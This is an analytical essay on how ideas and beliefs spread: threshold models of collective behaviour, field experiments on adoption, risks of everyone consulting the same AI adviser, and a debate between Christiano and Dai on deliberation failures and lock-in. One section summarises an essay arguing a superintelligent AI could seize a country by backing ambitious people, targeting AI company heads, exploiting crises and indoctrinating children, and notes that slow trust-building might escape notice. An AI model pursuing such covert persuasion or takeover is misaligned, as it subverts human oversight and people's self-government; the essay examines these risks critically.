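People influence one another, so a persuader doesn't have to convince everyone directly. An idea that would persuade only one in a hundred people who heard it alone might still spread through a whole town if the first person's example persuaded a second, the two together persuaded a third, and so on.

### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much this depends on small details. He studied choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where people look at what others have done before they decide. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must join before that person does, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone. He thought rumours could spread the same way, because some people need to hear a rumour from several others before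 they believe it enough to repeat it.

Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. Now suppose someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, so the riot ends there, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

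If people from the first crowd were tested one at a time, out of sight of the others, only 1 per cent of them would riot. Experiments on single conversations likewise measure only how many people an idea moves directly, which may be a poor guide to how many it would move once people could see each other's reactions.

The thresholds in the example are unusually neat, so Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve. Let F(r) be the share of people who will join once a share r of the population has joined. If r have joined in one round, F(r) will have joined by the next, and the spread stops when F(r) = r. The table shows the results for a large population with an average threshold of 25 per cent, where anyone with a threshold below zero is willing to start.

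| Standard deviation of thresholds (percentage points) | Share who eventually join |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1% |
| 12 | about 4% |
| 13 | nearly 100% |
| 50 | about 90% |
| 100 | about 66% |

With a standard deviation of 12, about 1.9 per cent of people start without any encouragement. They bring the total to 2.7 per cent, then 3.2, and growth stops at about 4. With a standard deviation of 13, 2.7 per cent start, and the total rises to 4.3, 5.6 and 6.8 per cent, then grows faster until nearly everyone has joined.

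Variety among people can therefore stop an idea or help it spread. If people are too alike, almost nobody joins first. With a little more variety, there are enough early joiners to set off the next group, but with a great deal more, many people never join. If 5 per cent of a population are enthusiasts and everyone else is waiting for 10 per cent to join, the idea stops at 5 per cent, but it would spread to everyone if the number of enthusiasts doubled.

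The influence of friends can close a gap like that. Granovetter imagines someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. If this person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice, the share who have joined appears to be 52.5 per cent (63 out of 120), so the person joins.

Chance also affects whether a behaviour or idea spreads. If every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common in a city, about half of the crowds of 100 that form there at random will have one rioter or none, whereas a crowd with exactly one person at each threshold would all riot. An idea that failed once could succeed later with a slightly different audience. If it had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each time somebody revived it, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a long reflection would leave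 time for many more than ten.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly either. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020), simulated people occasionally join too early, hold back too long or drop out. Their thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the point at which the outcome is most sensitive to small changes. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the riots in groups of 100 reached nearly everyone. With a small amount of randomness, all of them did. This took 10 rounds in groups of 1,000, compared with 25 in groups of 100, because a larger group has more people who might happen to act early. Groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. A gap of one person in the thresholds would therefore give a population of billions almost no protection, although a wide gap still might.

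### What real people do

Evidence about individual thresholds has been scarce, as *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) points out. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) measured the thresholds of 399 people. Participants could take 100 points or draw a ball from an urn of 40, winning 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange. They said what they would do if none, one, two, three or all of four other participants chose to draw. About 93 per cent of the response patterns fitted a threshold.

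When participants could see that 36 of the 40 balls were blue, 14 per cent let other people's choices affect theirs, compared with 58 per cent when half the balls were hidden and most of the visible ones were blue. Among those willing to draw at all, the average threshold for drawing rose from 0.3 other people to 1.6. With every version of the urn, some people drew regardless of what the others did and some never drew.

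The researchers then gave these thresholds to simulated people in a network. Drawing from the urn spread when most of the visible balls were blue, but stalled when half were orange or when all 40 were hidden. Moral questions are more like the urn with hidden balls than one with visible balls. If people treat moral questions the way they treated the hidden balls, they will rely more on each other's opinions, and a new moral idea will be harder to start. But Lazzaro and colleagues warn that lotteries may be a poor guide to morally charged choices.

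In a field experiment in Malawi, a useful farming method often failed to spread. *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2020) describes how government advisers trained two farmers in each of 200 villages to plant maize in pits, a method that had raised yields by 40 to 100 per cent in controlled tests. In 50 of the villages, the advisers chose the farmers in their usual way. After three years, the method had not spread at all in 45 per cent of these villages. In another 50, the researchers used a threshold model to choose two farmers with contacts in common, so that some neighbours would hear about the method from both. The method was then 56 per cent more likely to reach at least one other farmer, but only about 11 per cent of farmers in those villages adopted it. The model helped the researchers choose whom to train, but the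 method came nowhere near taking over the population, even though it was useful to farmers.

Other studies also find that people respond to several friends more than to one. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) analysed a nationwide experiment that encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. The two friends' signals strengthened each other. *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement* (State and Adamic) studied the 3 million Facebook users who changed their profile picture to an equals sign in March 2013 to support same-sex marriage. Most had seen several friends do it first, but this is weaker evidence of influence because friends often share political views anyway.

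A minority can sometimes change what everyone does. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* describes a theory that a group will abandon a convention once about 25 per cent of its members push for a new one. The researchers tested it on groups who had agreed on a name for something. But people in such a group mainly want to use the same name as everyone else, and they can switch names without believing that the new one is truer.

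People can also change a picture or join a riot without changing their minds, so these studies are about conduct more than belief. But belief can spread in a similar way, because it is often sensible to treat other people's acceptance of an idea as evidence for it. This goes wrong when people count copied judgements as independent ones. In the square, the last person to join sees 99 others, but 98 of them were following those who had joined before them. Beaman and colleagues assume in their model that a farmer who hears the same report from two neighbours counts it as two pieces of evidence, even if both neighbours got it from the same source. They cite laboratory evidence from India that people do learn this way. If most people everywhere do, then an idea that isn't very persuasive itself could spread by exploiting a shared flaw in how people interpret agreement.

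### Persuading the people who decide

A persuader may need to convince only a few people if those few decide for everyone. Suppose each person independently has a 30 per cent chance of accepting an argument. The persuader would almost certainly lose a national referendum, but would have about a 10 per cent chance of convincing a majority of a nine-person committee and a 30 per cent chance of convincing a sole ruler. A persuader who could choose which official to approach would have better odds.

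*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI should be able to take control of a country by helping ambitious people, since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte each took control of one. The AI could back many such people and then concentrate on those who made progress. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be early targets, because they already expect AI to turn out well and their products reach so many people.

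The essay reports a friend's objection that people already compete fiercely for power, so easy ways of seizing it are unlikely to remain unused. The friend adds that societies adapt. An intruder can take over a working computer within a minute, but people notice when strange things happen and push back. The essay replies that political geniuses have overcome this resistance in times of crisis. Lenin failed for years before war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait for one. The essay also predicts that AI will cause crises of its own, such as by putting many people out of work.

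History shows that one person can take over a country, but these three leaders also used force, so their careers are weaker evidence about persuasion. The essay accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many candidates would improve the odds less than it seems if each failed attempt put everyone else on guard. The friend's objection is strongest against visible attempts. If an AI slowly won the trust of one company head over months of ordinary work, there might be nothing strange for anyone to notice.

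Citizens can obey a government without agreeing with it, so controlling a government does not by itself capture a population. Rulers could capture one by controlling schools and newspapers for long enough that few people remembered the alternatives. The essay suggests that an AI that found adults too hard to convert could similarly start with children, as religions have done.

### Asking the same advisers

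Millions of people could also make the same mistake separately because they all asked the same adviser. Suppose people thinking for themselves get a certain kind of question wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and an AI adviser gets it wrong 3 per cent of the time. When people think for themselves, about 80 per cent of them get each question right and can point out the mistake to the rest. If everyone follows the adviser instead, each person will be right far more often, but on each question there is a 3 per cent chance that everyone is wrong and nobody can point out the mistake. Over twenty such questions, the chance of at least one unanimous mistake is about 46 per cent.

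*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a related result proved by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. When many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off overall, even if it is better than anything each of them had before, because they all make the same mistakes.

Switching to another company's AI may not help much, because the errors of the three companies' models in Spiro's study were far more correlated than those of human forecasters, which typically have a correlation of between 0.1 and 0.3. Spiro also tested whether people had started to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared. The human forecasts did move towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people getting closer to the truth. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated,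 so it could easily have missed one. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Someone asking a chatbot about medicine or ethics may be much more willing to do so.

How much people come to think alike probably depends on what they ask AI to do. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) mentions research in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but also more similar to each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that programmers who use AI may adopt the same technical conventions but still solve problems differently, and that their approaches are more likely to converge if they also let the AI choose the strategy. By that reasoning, people who used AI to look up facts for a moral debate would keep more of their differences than people who asked it what to conclude.

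A shared mistake may not last if its consequences discourage people from repeating it. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the AI agents did. The agents began in extreme agreement, but whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. If everyone chooses the same haulier, its lorries fill up and its prices can rise, but nothing similar happens when everyone adopts the same moral view.

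### Ideas that discourage second thoughts

An idea can come to dominate without being especially persuasive if people who accept it rarely reconsider. Suppose a society always holds one of two views. In each generation, it has a 10 per cent chance of switching if it holds the first view and a 0.1 per cent chance if it holds the second. It will spend about 99 per cent of its history holding the second.

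People might hold on to a view because its followers punish doubters or regard doubt as a sign of bad character. Scholars might then avoid any research that could get them into trouble. Thresholds apply to dissent as well. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first. A population could similarly be full of people who privately doubt a doctrine and are waiting for somebody else to say so.

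That kind of silence may be fragile. In the simulations, a few people acting early by chance could lead everyone else to follow, and Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may help to explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union. A view that people only pretend to hold could disappear quickly in the same way, so a view that lasted for centuries would probably have to stop people from doubting in private too.

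### How much bad deliberation could cost

In 2021 the AI safety writers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai discussed online how often people would go permanently wrong in these ways. Christiano had proposed separating deliberation, in which people work out what they want, from competition, in which they fight wars, make money and run campaigns. People could take their time over deliberation while AI systems kept them safe and competed on their behalf. He admitted that persuasion didn't fit neatly into either category, because people need to hear each other's arguments to deliberate well, but hearing them also exposes people to manipulation.

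Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by a very large amount, easily more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from "hard" ones. Neither derived these figures from data. Even Christiano's lower estimates would make bad deliberation one of the most serious risks humanity faces. He agreed that people neglected the problem, though he would give it lower priority than Dai would.

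Christiano and Dai differed partly over whether people eventually abandon bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. Dai replied that such evidence would be hard to get, since nobody can see into the far future, but that current backsliding was severe. For example, people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen, and he could not persuade them otherwise. He compared beliefs to clothes, which people wear partly to send signals, and thought standards of reasoning could drift as fashions do.

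Most measured persuasion effects fade, which gives Christiano some support, but the participants in those studies had one conversation and then went back to their ordinary lives, whereas believers usually have friends who keep reminding them of what they believe. History is also a limited guide, because societies that went wrong in the past nearly always had neighbours who thought differently, which would not be true if the whole world had made the same mistake.

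Dai and Christiano also differed over how far competition has kept people's reasoning sound. Dai suggested that the European Enlightenment's standards of reasoning had spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others, or because other societies copied them to avoid being conquered or to live as well. Without that pressure, he thought, people might not know how to deliberate properly at all. Christiano agreed that competition was a useful check, and found the idea of a world where the only remedy for a bad idea was to wait for someone to abandon it a little scary. But he thought competitive pressure might prevent only about half of the easy failures and few of the hard ones.

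Competition seems a much better check on some beliefs than on others. A country with a false theory of metallurgy will make bad guns and may lose a war, but slave-owning empires competed successfully for centuries with a false theory of justice. If competition mainly rewards accurate beliefs about the physical world, people who gave it up would lose some careful habits of thought but not a reliable test of their values.

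The most important factor may be how soon people can make a view permanent. Christiano thought the main cause of the easy failures would be people locking in a poor view before they could improve it. Suppose a society would drop a bad view after 50 years on average, but will make it permanent as soon as it can. Suppose also that dropping the view and gaining the ability to lock it in each have a constant chance of happening each year. If the ability arrives after 200 years on average, the bad view becomes permanent one time in five. If it arrives after 10 years on average, the view becomes permanent five times in six. Two people could therefore agree about how quickly societies recover from bad ideas and still disagree greatly about how much value those societies will lose.

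In a later essay, *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai argues that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, partly because flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments can easily manipulate them. He thinks more time to think won't be enough unless people also correct these flaws, and that the process could go wrong before they do. In a reply, Toby Ord agrees with much of this but expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. He bases his optimism on about three thousand years of moral progress, which people often made in very difficult circumstances. That record is encouraging about ordinary errors, but it comes from a time when nobody had a machine that could search for the most persuasive bad argument.

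### Separation, limits and delay

Christiano discussed one safeguard in which communities deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. This would work well against cascades, since an idea that spreads by example can't reach people who never see the example. It would also preserve differences between the communities. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* credits moral progress to networks of people with different blind spots who correct each other, and worries that a few AI systems could dominate those networks.

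Separation has a serious drawback as a defence against a shared exploit. In the earlier invented example, a population that considers a million ideas has a 63 per cent chance of meeting one that permanently wins over nearly everyone. If ten separate communities each considered a different million, the chance that all ten would fall is only about 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one would fall is above 99.99 per cent. When the communities met again, they would almost certainly include one that could pass the exploit on to the others. Christiano suggested that communities might share details of their history to regain each other's trust. Those details could show how a strange view had taken hold, though people would have to study them without hearing the argument that had spread it. If the communities refused to listen to one another at all, they would lose each other's good ideas as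 well. Agreement among all ten would not prove that they had succeeded, because a shared exploit could lead them to the same conclusion.

Christiano was most inclined to restrict some binding commitments that AI might make possible, such as instructing AI systems to enforce today's values forever. He did not assume that democracies would avoid such commitments, since a majority can lock in a mistake as well as a dictator can. A restriction would help if a leader or a temporary majority had fallen for a bad idea, because their successors could undo the damage. It would help much less against a shared exploit that also discouraged second thoughts, because people would be free to change course but would not want to, and they could repeal the restriction itself.

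A society could prevent a repeal only by making the restriction permanent, which is also a binding commitment. The commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* considers going further and tying the future to the values of humanity in 2026, so that no later doctrine could move people too far from them. The commenter concedes that earlier civilisations would have used such a rule to lock in wives' obedience to their husbands.

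Delay is the simplest of these safeguards, and it suits the kind of persuasion that researchers have measured so far. If most of an argument's effect disappears within a year, a society that waits several years before acting on it will avoid many mistakes. The effect of a shared exploit would not fade, so waiting would not free the people it had captured, and the idea could spread to more people in the meantime. Delay could still help if some people had resisted the idea or never heard it, and if the rules let them reopen the question. The speed of spread also matters, and Ord expects traps to be slow. A ten-year wait may be long enough for an idea that takes a century to spread, as a religious movement might, but it would be too short if nearly everyone had accepted the idea before anyone thought to begin the wait.
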